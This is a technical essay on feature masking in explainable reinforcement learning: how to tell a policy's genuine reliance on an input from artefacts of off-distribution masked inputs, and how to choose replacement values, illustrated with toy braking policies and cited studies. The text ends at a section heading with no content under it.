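# Testing whether a learned policy relies on a feature: how to tell real dependence from the side effects of masking

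## Policies, features and what masking measures

A policy is a function that takes an agent's observation and returns an action, or a probability for each available action. The agent can be a program that plays a video game, a robot arm, or software that recommends treatment for patients with sepsis. The function is now usually a neural network, and nobody can tell from its parameters which parts of the observation affect its output. Researchers therefore use masking, which means replacing one part of the observation, leaving the rest alone, and checking whether the action changes. Masking takes only a few lines of code, but the result is harder to interpret because the altered observation may be unlike anything in the policy's training, and the network will still return an action.

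Saulières (2026), in *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, writes a deterministic policy as $\pi(s)=a$ and a stochastic one as $\pi(a\mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$. A list of features $f_1,\dots,f_n$ describes the state of the environment. Many agents receive only partial information about the state, called the observation, $o$. A feature of the observation is any part that an experimenter can change separately, such as a sensor reading, a region of an image, or the position of another agent. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the observation into features. Puri, Verma and colleagues (2019), in *Explain Your Move*, treat each of the 64 squares as a feature in chess and each pixel as a feature in Atari games.

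*Cloak* (2026) describes vision-language-action models, a type of robot policy, as mapping camera images, a language instruction and the robot's joint positions to movements. The model in that paper receives two camera views and eight joint values, seven for the arm and one for the gripper. When the gripper is visible to a camera, the observation therefore includes it twice, as a joint value and as a patch of the image, and masking the patch leaves the joint value in place.

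### Training and the visited distribution

Engineers train policies mainly by reward or by imitation. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts and receives a numerical reward, such as the change in score in an Atari game. Training makes actions with a high return more likely. The return is the sum of later rewards, $\sum_k \gamma^k r_{t+k+1}$, where the discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. Imitation learning needs no reward and instead fits the network to the actions of someone demonstrating the task, typically by remote control if the task is for a robot.

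Either way, the policy's actions affect its later observations. An image classifier's label for one photograph has no influence on the next photograph, whereas a game agent that moves left gets a different screen from one that moves right. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, set out what this can cost an imitator. Write $d_\pi^t$ for the distribution of states at step $t$ when the policy $\pi$ has chosen every action up to then. The average over a run of $T$ steps,

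$$d_\pi=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} d_\pi^t,$$

is the visited distribution: the situations the policy gets into, with their frequencies. In a complicated environment nobody can compute it, but anyone can sample from it by letting the policy run. One such run is a rollout. Now suppose an imitator errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's visited distribution. Over $T$ steps it can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ mistakes rather than $T\epsilon$, because a single mistake can lead to states that the expert never demonstrated, where further mistakes are likelier. With $\epsilon=0.01$ and $T=100$, that is the difference between one mistake and a hundred.

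A trained policy has therefore practiced on a limited range of inputs, which its own behavior may have helped select. *Measuring and Characterizing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Witty, Lee and colleagues, 2018) sorts states by whether the policy reaches them, only some other policy would, or no policy could. Its main test used Amidar, a Pac-Man-style game in which the player scores by tracing line segments on a grid. Filling in one segment before play began left the agent at least as close to finishing the level, but its reward fell by an order of magnitude. The change hid nothing from the agent, but it made the starting position off-distribution, meaning that training never or almost never produced it.

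### The effect of a mask at one observation

To mask feature $i$, an experimenter puts a replacement value $v$ in its place before the observation reaches the policy. The effect at a single observation is

$$\Delta_i(o)=D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o),\ \pi(\cdot\mid o_{i\leftarrow v})\big),$$

where $o_{i\leftarrow v}$ is the observation with the replacement made and $D$ is some measure of the difference between two outputs. Averaging $\Delta_i(o)$ over observations from rollouts gives the effect on the visited distribution.

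Masking always replaces a feature with some value, even when the method seems to simply delete it. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) describes "feature pruning", which sets every weight leading out of one input neuron to zero. Setting the input itself to zero would have the same effect, so pruning is masking with $v=0$. The same paper also uses shuffling of a feature's values across observations, a form of marginal sampling because the replacement doesn't depend on the rest of the current observation. Beechey and Şimşek (2025), in *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning*, use a definition based on conditional sampling, which averages the policy's output over the states it visits that match the current one on the unmasked features.

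For $D$, the crudest choice is 1 if the most probable action changes and 0 if it stays the same. A finer one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum_a p(a)\ln\frac{p(a)}{q(a)}$, with $p$ the original probabilities and $q$ those after masking. Take an invented policy for Pong, the game of two paddles and a ball, which can move its paddle up or down or leave it where it is:

| Observation | Up | Stay | Down | Chosen action | KL divergence |
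|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | up | 0 |
| Opponent's paddle masked | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.10 | stay | 0.21 |
| Score display masked | 0.45 | 0.35 | 0.20 | up | 0.13 |

For the opponent's paddle the sum is $0.7\ln\frac{0.7}{0.4}+0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.5}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.1}\approx 0.21$. Masking the score display has no effect by the crude measure, but by the KL divergence it has more than half the effect of masking the paddle. The KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions, and exchanging $p$ and $q$ gives 0.23 for the paddle.

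When actions are continuous, researchers can take the squared difference between the actions with and without masking. If masking moves a commanded joint angle from 0.30 to 0.10 radians, the effect is 0.04 in squared radians, or about 131 in squared degrees. The result therefore means little without its units and a sense of how much the action normally varies.

Robotics papers often instead report the drop in task success over whole rollouts. This is a different quantity because the mask stays on from step to step, an altered action changes the next observation, and small effects can accumulate into a failure or cancel out. Success rates can also miss a change in behaviour. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026) removed objects from a robot's wrist-camera view and found that the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ succeeded in 2.7% of attempts both with and without its joint readings. But a measure of adverse physical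 interactions fell from 12.6% of steps without the readings to 9.5% with them.

### Lost information or a strange input

Training directly constrains a network's outputs only on the training inputs, and many networks that agree on those inputs disagree on others. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, demonstrated this with models for image recognition, medical imaging, language and health records. They varied arbitrary choices such as the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights. The resulting models did equally well on held-out data similar to the training data but performed differently on stress tests. *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) similarly reports that policies from separate training runs can behave differently even when their final returns look alike.

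A toy policy shows what this does to masking. Let the action be $u=wx+b+cz$, where $x$ is the distance to a target and $z$ is a status light that read 1 throughout training. Suppose the correct action is proportional to $x$, with no constant offset. Training then drives $b+c$ to zero, but the data are silent on how to split the offset between $b$ and $c$. Since $z$ is always 1, each step of plain gradient descent adds the same amount to both, and the gap $c-b$ keeps its random initial value. Training ends with

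$$c=\frac{c_0-b_0}{2}.$$

Masking the light by setting $z=0$ changes the action by $-c$. The squared difference is 0.16 if the initial values were $c_0=0.6$ and $b_0=-0.2$, but 0.01 if they were $0.1$ and $-0.1$. The two policies behave identically on every training observation, and the light carried no information because it never varied. Yet one policy seems sixteen times as dependent on it as the other. With weight decay, a common setting that pulls parameters towards zero, the gap and the apparent dependence both shrink during training.

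If we instead replace $x$ with another distance that was common in training, the observation is still ordinary, and the action changes by $w$ times the change in distance, where $w$ was determined by the data. This is genuine reliance, meaning dependence that the policy learned and that shapes its actions on inputs it really receives. The response to the light going out is a masking artefact, a change caused by the strangeness of the masked input. In real networks, with millions of parameters, masking produces both effects at once, and $\Delta_i(o)$ gives a single number for the two combined.

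*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (Hase, Xie and Bansal, 2021) gives an example from language models with the same structure. A model learns to classify the sentiment of single words, and a researcher explains its classifications by replacing each word with a special placeholder. Every explanation then depends on the model's output for the placeholder. Because the placeholder never occurred in training, the initial weights and the designer's settings largely determine that output.

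They also dispute the usual claim that nobody can tell whether a drop in performance comes from the missing information or from the shift in distribution. For one particular trained network, they argue, there is no ambiguity, because replacing the features changed the output. Asking what would have happened if masked inputs had been normal means asking about a different network with different training. They object that people take a feature's importance to reflect what the model learned from data, when on unfamiliar inputs it also depends on the seed and the settings. This seems right, but it makes the difficulty more precise without removing it. The toy policy does compute its output from its status light, but a masking result alone doesn't show whether training produced that dependence.

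Theory also describes how one common type of network behaves far from its training data. The units of a ReLU network output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged, so the network computes a function made of linear pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves, for two-layer networks under simplifying assumptions about training, that outputs outside the training range quickly become linear along any direction away from the origin. Experiments with other depths and widths agree. According to *Exactness at Inference* (2026), such networks can also become arbitrarily confident there, because the outermost pieces extend without end. A policy may therefore respond to an extreme replacement value with near certainty even if the response is meaningless. These results concern extreme values, so they have less bearing on a grey patch in which every pixel has an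 ordinary brightness and only the combination is new.

### Early use on game-playing agents

Masking came to game-playing agents from image classification, where researchers had covered parts of a picture with grey squares. In *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017) instead blurred a small region around one location at a time, because they worried that a flat square adds its own edges and colours. They scored each location by $\frac{1}{2}\lVert\pi_u(I)-\pi_u(I')\rVert^2$, where $I$ and $I'$ are the original and blurred frames and $\pi_u$ is the network's output just before it is converted to probabilities. The scores, laid over the screen, form a saliency map. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks*, Iyer, Li and colleagues (2018) masked whole objects in Ms. Pac-Man with the background colour. They measured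 $Q(s,a)-Q(s_o,a)$, which is how much the network's predicted return for its chosen action falls when object $o$ is masked. Puri and colleagues pointed out that removing a chess queen shifts the predicted return of every move, so both scores can rate the queen as important to a move that doesn't involve it. Their method, SARFA, published at a conference in 2020, gives a high score only when the mask specifically lowers the relative value of the chosen move. Chess players solved 72% of puzzles with SARFA's maps, compared with 57% with no map and 41% and 25% with maps from the two older methods. However, a map can help people find a good move without correctly showing how the program found it. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (2021) later compared four such methods.

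### From a change in action to a claim about use

Masking can identify a feature that a policy relies on. Greydanus and colleagues trained some agents on frames with added "hint pixels" that encoded an expert's move, and others on frames with random hints. Nobody could tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games. However, the hints were a strong cue that the experimenters had planted themselves, and in ordinary use nobody knows beforehand which features a policy relies on.

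*VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) masked parts of the camera images of several robot policies by painting over them with background, blacking them out or pixelating them. Unsurprisingly, painting over the target object cut the average success of $\pi_{0.5}$ by 76 points. Masking the background also lowered average success for every model, and the paper concludes from this that the policies exploit the layout of the scene. That may be right, but blacking out the background also produces a very unusual image, which could also explain the drop. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019), which found that researchers seldom tested the claims they drew from saliency maps, had raised the same problem for Atari agents. Masks produce images that the game itself could not, and on those images the learned function "may not be well-defined". *See like a Robot* (2026) goes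 further than most papers by comparing its mask with others of equal size placed elsewhere.

Even a real dependence can mislead, because the policy may use the feature for an unexpected purpose. Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, discuss Pong agents whose importance maps highlight the ball and both paddles, as a sensible player's would, but the agents were using the opponent's paddle to estimate the height of the ball.

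If masking a feature changes the action, the experimenter has learned how the network responds to one altered input. But people usually want to make a claim about what the policy learned in training and what it does on the inputs it really receives. The changed action alone is not enough to show that the policy uses the feature.

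## Say first what "relies on the feature" means

When a mask changes an action, researchers usually report that the policy relies on the masked feature. They could mean any of three things:

- *functional dependence*: changing the feature's value changes the network's output;
- *a difference on visited inputs*: the feature affects the action among observations that the policy really meets;
- *learned use*: training taught the policy to use the feature.

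Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) write in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that an explanation's accuracy "can only be assessed against a definite claim". They discuss explanations of prediction models, such as the models banks use to refuse credit, but the point also applies to policies.

Functional dependence is the easiest of the three to prove. Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, work backwards from what it would take for a feature to be irrelevant. A function $f$ does not depend on feature $i$ if

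$$\sup_{x,\,x'}\ |f(x)-f(x')|=0,$$

where $x$ and $x'$ range over all pairs of inputs that differ only in that feature. The formula makes no reference to how often an input occurs. So a single mask that changes the output proves functional dependence, however strange the masked input. Disproving it is much harder, because an unchanged output at one replacement value leaves all the other values open.

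To show that a feature changes the policy's actions on visited inputs, a researcher needs two observations from the visited distribution that differ only in that feature and lead to different actions. Recorded rollouts may contain such pairs. A masked observation can replace one of the two only if it could have occurred in a rollout.

Learned use implies that if the feature had been useless in training, the policy would have ended up less sensitive to it. Experiments on the finished network alone can't settle this, so researchers also need to compare that network with others that were trained differently, or know a good deal about its training data.

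In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for image classifiers. They trained three groups of networks to tell cats from dogs. The first group's photographs had a translucent watermark on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, the second's had it on half of each, and the third's had no watermark. The first group learned to use the watermark. Their score on a standard accuracy measure, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark stopped predicting the animal. But five popular methods for scoring the importance of pixels highlighted the watermark in every group, including the networks trained without it. The watermark's presence in the test image explained over 45% of the variation in its importance, while its role in training explained at most 3%. These methods trace scores back through the network instead of using masks,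 so the figures don't transfer directly to masking, but they show that an importance score can be very poor evidence of learned use.

### Four policies that brake alike

Take a car with two inputs, a sensor $A$ and a warning light $B$, each either 0 or 1. In training they were always equal, and half the time both were 1:

$$P(1,1)=P(0,0)=\tfrac12,\qquad P(1,0)=P(0,1)=0.$$

One policy brakes if $A$ is 1, a second if $B$ is 1, a third if both are 1, and a fourth if at least one is 1. All four brake on $(1,1)$ and none brakes on $(0,0)$, so recordings from training, which contain only these two cases, can't distinguish them.

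Now mask $B$ at the observation $(1,1)$. Setting it to 0 gives the input $(1,0)$. Marginal sampling, which draws $B$ from its recorded values, gives $(1,1)$ half the time and $(1,0)$ the other half. Conditional sampling draws $B$ from the values that occurred together with $A=1$, and the only such value is 1. The braking probabilities are:

| Policy brakes if | $B$ set to 0 | $B$ from its recorded values | $B$ drawn to fit $A$ |
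|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $B$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $A$ and $B$ | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| $A$ or $B$ | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Setting $B$ to 0 proves functional dependence for two of the policies. It misses the "or" policy's dependence because $A$ alone is enough to make that policy brake at this observation, so the result is the same as for the $A$ policy, which never reads the light. Setting $B$ to 1 from $(0,0)$ distinguishes them, because the "or" policy brakes and the $A$ policy doesn't. The mixed inputs $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ together identify all four policies. In the order of the table, their braking outputs on these two inputs are 1 and 0, 0 and 1, 0 and 0, and 1 and 1. Marginal sampling only halves the effects of setting $B$ to 0, because half of its draws restore the original value.

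When $B$ is drawn to fit $A$, the action does not change, even for the policy that reads only $B$. The method therefore fails as a test of functional dependence, but it correctly tests whether $B$ makes a difference on visited inputs. That policy computes every braking decision from the light, but no two visited situations differ only in the light. Its behaviour on visited inputs shows that $A$ and $B$ together make a difference, but not how much each contributes. For all four policies, $B$ alone carries one bit of information about the action, but none once $A$ is known. A researcher who wants to stay within the visited distribution can mask $A$ and $B$ together by replacing $(1,1)$ with $(0,0)$. Both pairs of values are common, and the change stops all four policies from braking.

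Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, used the same two equal features with the function $f(x_1,x_2)=x_1$. When combined with Shapley values, which share out credit among features, conditional sampling goes wrong in the opposite direction here by crediting $x_2$, which the function never uses. Janzing et al. conclude that marginal sampling is right in general, because the numbers a program receives cause its output, whatever the correlations among things in the world, and an experimenter can set each number separately. This is a good defence of testing functional dependence. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) still mainly uses conditional sampling, because it measures dependence on the information in a feature.

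*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) argues that the choice should depend on what the explanation is for. Someone refused a loan wants to know which entries the bank's own model responds to, and gains nothing from changing an entry that the model doesn't read. A biologist looking for the genes behind a drug response isn't interested in one particular fitted model and would rather see the credit spread over genes that vary together. Someone about to install one of the braking policies in a car, like the loan applicant, needs to know which inputs that particular policy responds to.

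Large networks can differ in far more of these hidden ways than functions of two binary inputs can. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev and colleagues, 2020) proves that for any classifier, one can construct another that behaves the same on the data but has arbitrarily manipulated explanation maps.

### Letting the sensor and the light disagree

Suppose instead that $A$ and $B$ disagree in 5% of training observations, split evenly between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$. Each agreeing case then has probability 0.475. When $A$ is 1, $B$ is also 1 with probability $0.475/0.5=0.95$, so conditional sampling sometimes produces a disagreement. Suppose also that the demonstrator whose driving the policies imitate brakes exactly when $A$ is 1.

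| Policy brakes if | At $(1,0)$ | At $(0,1)$ | Braking probability at $(1,1)$, $B$ drawn to fit $A$ | Bits $B$ adds about the action once $A$ is known | Mistakes in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $A$ | brakes | doesn't | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| $B$ | doesn't | brakes | 0.95 | 0.29 | 5% |
| $A$ and $B$ | doesn't | doesn't | 0.95 | 0.14 | 2.5% |
| $A$ or $B$ | brakes | brakes | 1 | 0.14 | 2.5% |

Masking is no longer necessary, because a researcher can find one observation of each mixed kind in the recordings and look at what the policy did. If the observations are independent, 200 of them contain both kinds with probability $1-2(0.975)^{200}+(0.95)^{200}$, or about 99%. Consecutive frames of a drive are far from independent, so real recordings would have to be longer. Setting $B$ to 0 at $(1,1)$ is also a better test now, because it gives an observation that training produced one time in forty.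 If the action changes, the light makes a difference on visited inputs.

The disagreements also favor $A$ during training, though perhaps not strongly enough, because a policy that uses only the light is still right 95% of the time. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) proves a general version of this for rewards scaled between 0 and 1. If a share $\alpha$ of training situations distinguish the intended goal from a substitute, and training stops within $\varepsilon\ge\alpha$ of the best possible return, then a policy that pursues the substitute can be an acceptable result.

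They also trained agents to steer a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. In one version, the cheese was almost always in the top left corner, and agents given ordinary training kept heading for that corner until the cheese was elsewhere in about 10% of the training mazes. A task with keys and chests had a similar threshold. When the misleading cue was a dish that usually held the cheese, it was enough to put the cheese outside the dish in about 1% of the mazes. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) studied CoinRun, a platform game in which the coin is normally at the right-hand end of the level, and found that moving the coin in 2% of training levels made a large difference. So 5% may or may not be enough to make a policy read the sensor instead of the light.

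This also means that adding disagreements to the training data can't diagnose an existing policy, because training on them produces a new policy. To learn about the old one, a researcher has to find disagreements already in its training data, or present some at test time and accept that they are off-distribution.

Some disagreements appear only when the policy takes over from the demonstrator. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. A network learns to drive from video that includes the dashboard, where an indicator lights up whenever the driver brakes, and it learns to brake when the indicator is on. The recordings show a pedestrian ahead with the indicator off only in the moment before the driver brakes, but when the network drives, that situation lasts for as long as the network fails to brake.

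In experiments with Pong, some imitators saw the previous action drawn on the screen. They predicted held-out demonstrations better than imitators without it, but scored worse when they played. *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists similar problems in current robot policies, including some policies that tie their actions to the camera's viewpoint and ignore the instruction. It also notes that some researchers blame a shift in the distribution of inputs and reject the causal description. Under either explanation, a claim about visited inputs has to specify whether the demonstrator or the policy visits them.

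### The argument from what people expect

When Hase, Xie and Bansal say there is no ambiguity about one trained network, they are talking about functional dependence. If masking with unfamiliar inputs is still objectionable, it must be for another reason. The reason Hase and colleagues give is "social misalignment", Jacovi and Goldberg's term for a mismatch between the kind of information an explanation communicates and the kind people expect.

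On off-distribution inputs, an importance score depends much more on the seed and the model's prior than on what the model learned from its data, which is what people expect the score to reflect. The prior is the model's leaning towards some functions before it has seen any data.

*Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations* (Sridhar, Xue and Wong, 2026) describes a brain-scan classifier that changed its answer from "tumor" to "healthy" when black squares covered parts of the scan away from the tumour, which was still visible. The squares caused the change, but this doesn't show that the classifier had learned to find signs of a tumour in the parts they covered.

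The argument starts from an assumption. Hase and colleagues suggest what people who have heard the standard description of such explanations expect, but they did not ask any of them. Their guess is reasonable for someone reading a saliency map but poor for an engineer who wants to know what happens when a sensor fails.

The second step is partly testable. Hase and colleagues trained ten seeds of each language model, but used them mainly to measure accuracy on masked text and scores on explanation metrics. Those scores changed a great deal when the models were also trained on masked text, which shows that unfamiliarity with masked text affects them. But the argument is about how much the explanation of a given input varies between seeds, which this result doesn't show.

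Better evidence about seeds comes from an experiment without masking. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained the language model BERT 100 times, with different seeds, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. Accuracy on ordinary test sentences stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences that swap subject and object, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", it ranged from 0% to 66.2%. The seed can evidently determine which of several rules a network learns when the training data hardly separate them.

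But this result also challenges Hase and colleagues' argument. The swapped sentences are plain English, and a network that fails on them has presumably learned a rule, such as attending to shared words and ignoring their order. Similarly, if one seed produces the policy that brakes on $A$ and another the policy that brakes on $B$, each policy has learned from data in which its cue perfectly predicted when to brake, so the seed's influence is not evidence that the dependence is an artefact.

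A linear version of the braking policy makes this easier to see. Let the braking signal be $u=w_AA+w_BB$, and train it to be 1 at $(1,1)$ and 0 at $(0,0)$. As in the toy policy with the status light, plain gradient descent preserves the initial gap between the two weights, but here their sum goes to 1. Training ends with

$$w_B=\frac12+\frac{w_{B,0}-w_{A,0}}{2},$$

where the subscript 0 marks initial values. Setting the light to 0 at $(1,1)$ lowers the signal by exactly $w_B$. With initial weights of 0.3 for the light and $-0.1$ for the sensor the drop is 0.7, and with the two exchanged it is 0.3. The seed accounts for the difference between 0.7 and 0.3. The $\frac12$ that both share comes from training, even though $(1,0)$ never occurred there. The status light had no such shared part, because its task needed no constant offset.

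The prior is just as hard to exclude. *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (2021) reports that networks trained on images with several equally good cues, such as colour, shape and size, largely shared an order of preference among them, even when their architectures and initial weights differed. They apparently favoured cues that are simpler to describe. Langosco and colleagues saw something similar in an agent trained in a maze where the reward was always a yellow line. When offered a red line and a yellow gem, the agent went for the gem in 89% of cases. Most people would say it had learned to go for yellow, but it didn't learn that from the data alone.

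Training can also change which cue a model relies on. In *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026), image classifiers for which texture had been highly predictive early in training often failed when texture and object pointed to different answers. They did better if the texture had been just as visible but less predictive. Learned use always comes from data, prior and seed together. The argument of Hase and colleagues is therefore a good reason not to infer learned use from functional dependence, but a dependence isn't an artefact just because a seed or a prior helped cause it.

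*Don't Explain Noise* (2022) sets a stricter standard. It concerns counterfactual explanations, which state what change to an input would have altered a classifier's decision, and it dismisses any that don't survive retraining as artefacts of the random training procedure. That rule is sensible for someone who wants to learn about the data or the training method, but it discards facts about the particular network that matter to someone who has to use it.

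### Why off-distribution behaviour can still count

A policy is a function of every observation its sensors can deliver, and training fixes its output for all of them, including those that never occurred in training. The carmaker installs this particular network, trained with this seed, rather than an average over the networks it might have trained. If the bulb behind the warning light burns out, the policy receives $(1,0)$, and two of the four policies fail to brake. That failure is equally dangerous to a pedestrian whether it came from the data or from the seed. Setting $B$ to 0 exactly simulates the burned-out bulb.

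Off-distribution tests can also show what a policy learned when ordinary tests can't. In Langosco and colleagues' version of CoinRun, the agent earned its reward by reaching the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. Going right and going for the coin were therefore indistinguishable on the training levels, like braking on $A$ and braking on $B$. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent generally ran past it to the end of the level, still dodging enemies and obstacles, and agents trained from different seeds did the same. The agent did pick up the coin a little more often than an agent that couldn't see it would have.

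*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find coins anywhere in it. This is direct evidence that the agents learned to use the coin, since changing the training data changed their response.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) is therefore too quick to dismiss a network's behaviour on such inputs as "extrapolation, not interpretation". The behaviour is extrapolation, but so was the agent's run to the end of the level, and that run was skilled enough that an accident of the initial weights is a poor explanation for it. Social misalignment also has a simpler remedy than a new model. A researcher who writes "the car stops braking if the light reads 0 while the sensor reads 1" gives readers no expectation about training that could mislead them.

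The case is strongest where the altered input could really occur. Bulbs can burn out and coins can lie anywhere in a level, but a game of Pong never covers the opponent's paddle with a grey rectangle. The policy's response to the rectangle therefore matters only as evidence of what the policy does with the paddle on ordinary screens, and a response to one strange input is weak evidence of that.

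## Choose the replacement value: fixed, blurred or drawn from recorded data

Masking a feature means putting something in its place, and the choice of replacement can decide the result. Shi and colleagues hid a robot's gripper from the policy $\pi_{0.5}$ in three ways. Its success rate fell by 53 percentage points when they painted over the gripper with background colour, by 12 when they pixelated it and by 7 when they blacked it out.

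### Zero, the mean and a typical value

Zero is the usual first choice because it needs no data and only one extra run of the network per observation. It is the right choice if the real sensor outputs zero when it fails. Otherwise, zero often represents a real measurement. For example, if a Pong policy receives the height of the opponent's paddle as a number from 0 to 100, zero puts the paddle at the edge of the screen.

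Many policies also rescale their inputs by subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation. If recorded heights have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 20, a zero inserted before rescaling reaches the network as −2.5, while a zero inserted afterwards represents a height of 50. Readers can't tell which test was run if a paper mentions only "zero masking". The equivalent in images is a black patch, which also adds edges. If the patch follows an object's outline, the image still shows where the object is.

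Replacing the feature with its mean requires some recorded data but still only one extra run. For a linear policy this is a neutral choice, because the action at the mean equals the average of the actions over all recorded values. Neural networks generally aren't linear, and the mean may be a value that never occurred. Suppose a drone in training met obstacles only one metre to its left or right, equally often. The mean position is straight ahead, where it never met an obstacle, so its response there could be anything.

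A researcher can avoid this by choosing a typical value that really occurred, such as the most common one. For an image region, this could be the recorded patch with the smallest total distance to all the others. The test then shows whether the policy acts differently under the current value than under the typical one, so it reveals nothing when the two are the same. Take a policy that brakes exactly when an alarm is lit, which happens in 1% of observations. Replacing the alarm's value with "off" changes the action in that 1% and nowhere else. The average effect is therefore 0.01, which on its own suggests that the alarm hardly matters.

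With any single fixed value, an unchanged action may just mean that the value was a poor choice, as with the policy that brakes if either the sensor or the light is on. Trying several values helps, and requires one run of the network per value.

### Blur and noise

Blurring a region removes its detail but keeps its rough layout, so it tests whether the policy needs the detail. However, no blur width affects every object equally. For example, on a black screen with a white ball of 2 by 2 pixels and a white paddle of 4 by 16 pixels, a Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 5 pixels reduces the ball's peak brightness to about 2.5% of the original, so the ball nearly vanishes. The paddle keeps about 28% and stays at the same height. If blurring the ball changes the action and blurring the paddle doesn't, the policy may still rely on both, because the paddle's position is still visible after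 the blur. A blurred patch in an otherwise sharp image is also off-distribution, though less obviously than a black square.

Noise can do two quite different jobs depending on its size. For small noise $\varepsilon$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, added to the input $x$ of a policy with a continuous action $f(x)$, the average squared change in the action is roughly

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+\varepsilon)-f(x))^2\big]\approx\sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2 .$$

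Adding small noise to the feature measures how steeply the action varies around the current input. It doesn't measure what happens when the feature's information is gone, because small noise leaves that information in place. Large noise destroys the information, but adds a grainy texture that no camera in training produced. It can also change the brightness. On a scale from 0 to 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.25, with the result clipped to that range, makes a black region brighter by 0.1 on average.

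Lin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LA4VLA*, added noise to the camera images of real robot policies. They used a standard deviation of 5 for pressing buttons and 15 for placing a drink, because the tasks differed in their sensitivity to noise. One policy's successes fell from 10 to 4 in 20 attempts at pressing buttons, but rose from 11 to 13 at placing a drink. With so few attempts, the rise could easily be chance. The two results can't show which task depends more on vision, because the experimenters adjusted the noise to each task.

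### Marginal sampling

Marginal sampling takes replacement values from the policy's own recordings. It tests whether the action depends on which of its ordinary values the feature has, once that value has no connection with the rest of the observation. The procedure is short:

1. Let the policy run for many episodes and store every observation with its episode number and time step.
2. Take a stored observation $o$ and compute the policy's output.
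3. Pick a random observation from the other episodes and copy its value of feature $i$ into $o$.
4. Run the policy on the altered observation and measure the change in output.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there are $K$ measurements, and average them.

With $v_k$ for the value copied on draw $k$, the estimate is

$$\hat\Delta_i(o)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} D\big(\pi(\cdot\mid o),\ \pi(\cdot\mid o_{i\leftarrow v_k})\big).$$

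The value has to come from another episode because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. A paddle height copied from a tenth of a second earlier would barely differ from the current one.

Each draw's command should also be compared with the original before averaging. If half the draws raise a joint command by 0.2 radians and the other half lower it by 0.2, the average squared change is 0.04. Averaging the commands first would give a change of zero and hide the dependence.

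Using $K$ draws takes $K$ extra runs of the network for every observation, and the random error shrinks only as $1/\sqrt K$, so halving it takes four times as many draws. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Interpretability*, measured 0.079 seconds for one run of $\pi_{0.5}$. At that speed, 50 draws for each of 1,000 observations would take about 66 minutes, which is practical for analysis after the fact but too slow while the robot is moving.

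Features that describe the same thing should be replaced together, as a block. If a policy reads a ball's horizontal position, vertical position and speed as separate numbers, a researcher who draws each from a different game may create a fast ball inside a wall. Copying all three from one recorded observation avoids this. For a robot with two cameras and joint sensors, the block for the gripper includes its patch in both views and its joint value. The result then applies to the whole block, not to any one feature in it. A block can be too large. If it is the entire observation, the researcher has swapped one real situation for another and learns only that the policy acts differently in different situations.

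A policy with memory needs replacement values drawn as a whole sequence, because it can compute how fast something is moving, either from the last few frames or from an internal state it carries from step to step. Suppose a ball's height over four frames is 10, 12, 14 and 16. Drawing each replacement separately might give 40, 7, 61 and 22, which are ordinary heights but make the ball appear to jump implausibly, by −33, +54 and −39. Copying a run of consecutive values from one other episode avoids this. If the policy's internal state builds up over the whole episode, the copied values need to be fed in from the start.

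In a live rollout, even an opponent's paddle sequence copied from an earlier game is flawed. The paddle moves smoothly, but it follows the earlier game's ball and doesn't react to the agent's current actions. If the test replays stored observations instead, the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, but the test can measure only changes in single actions, not their consequences.

### Ordinary values in impossible combinations

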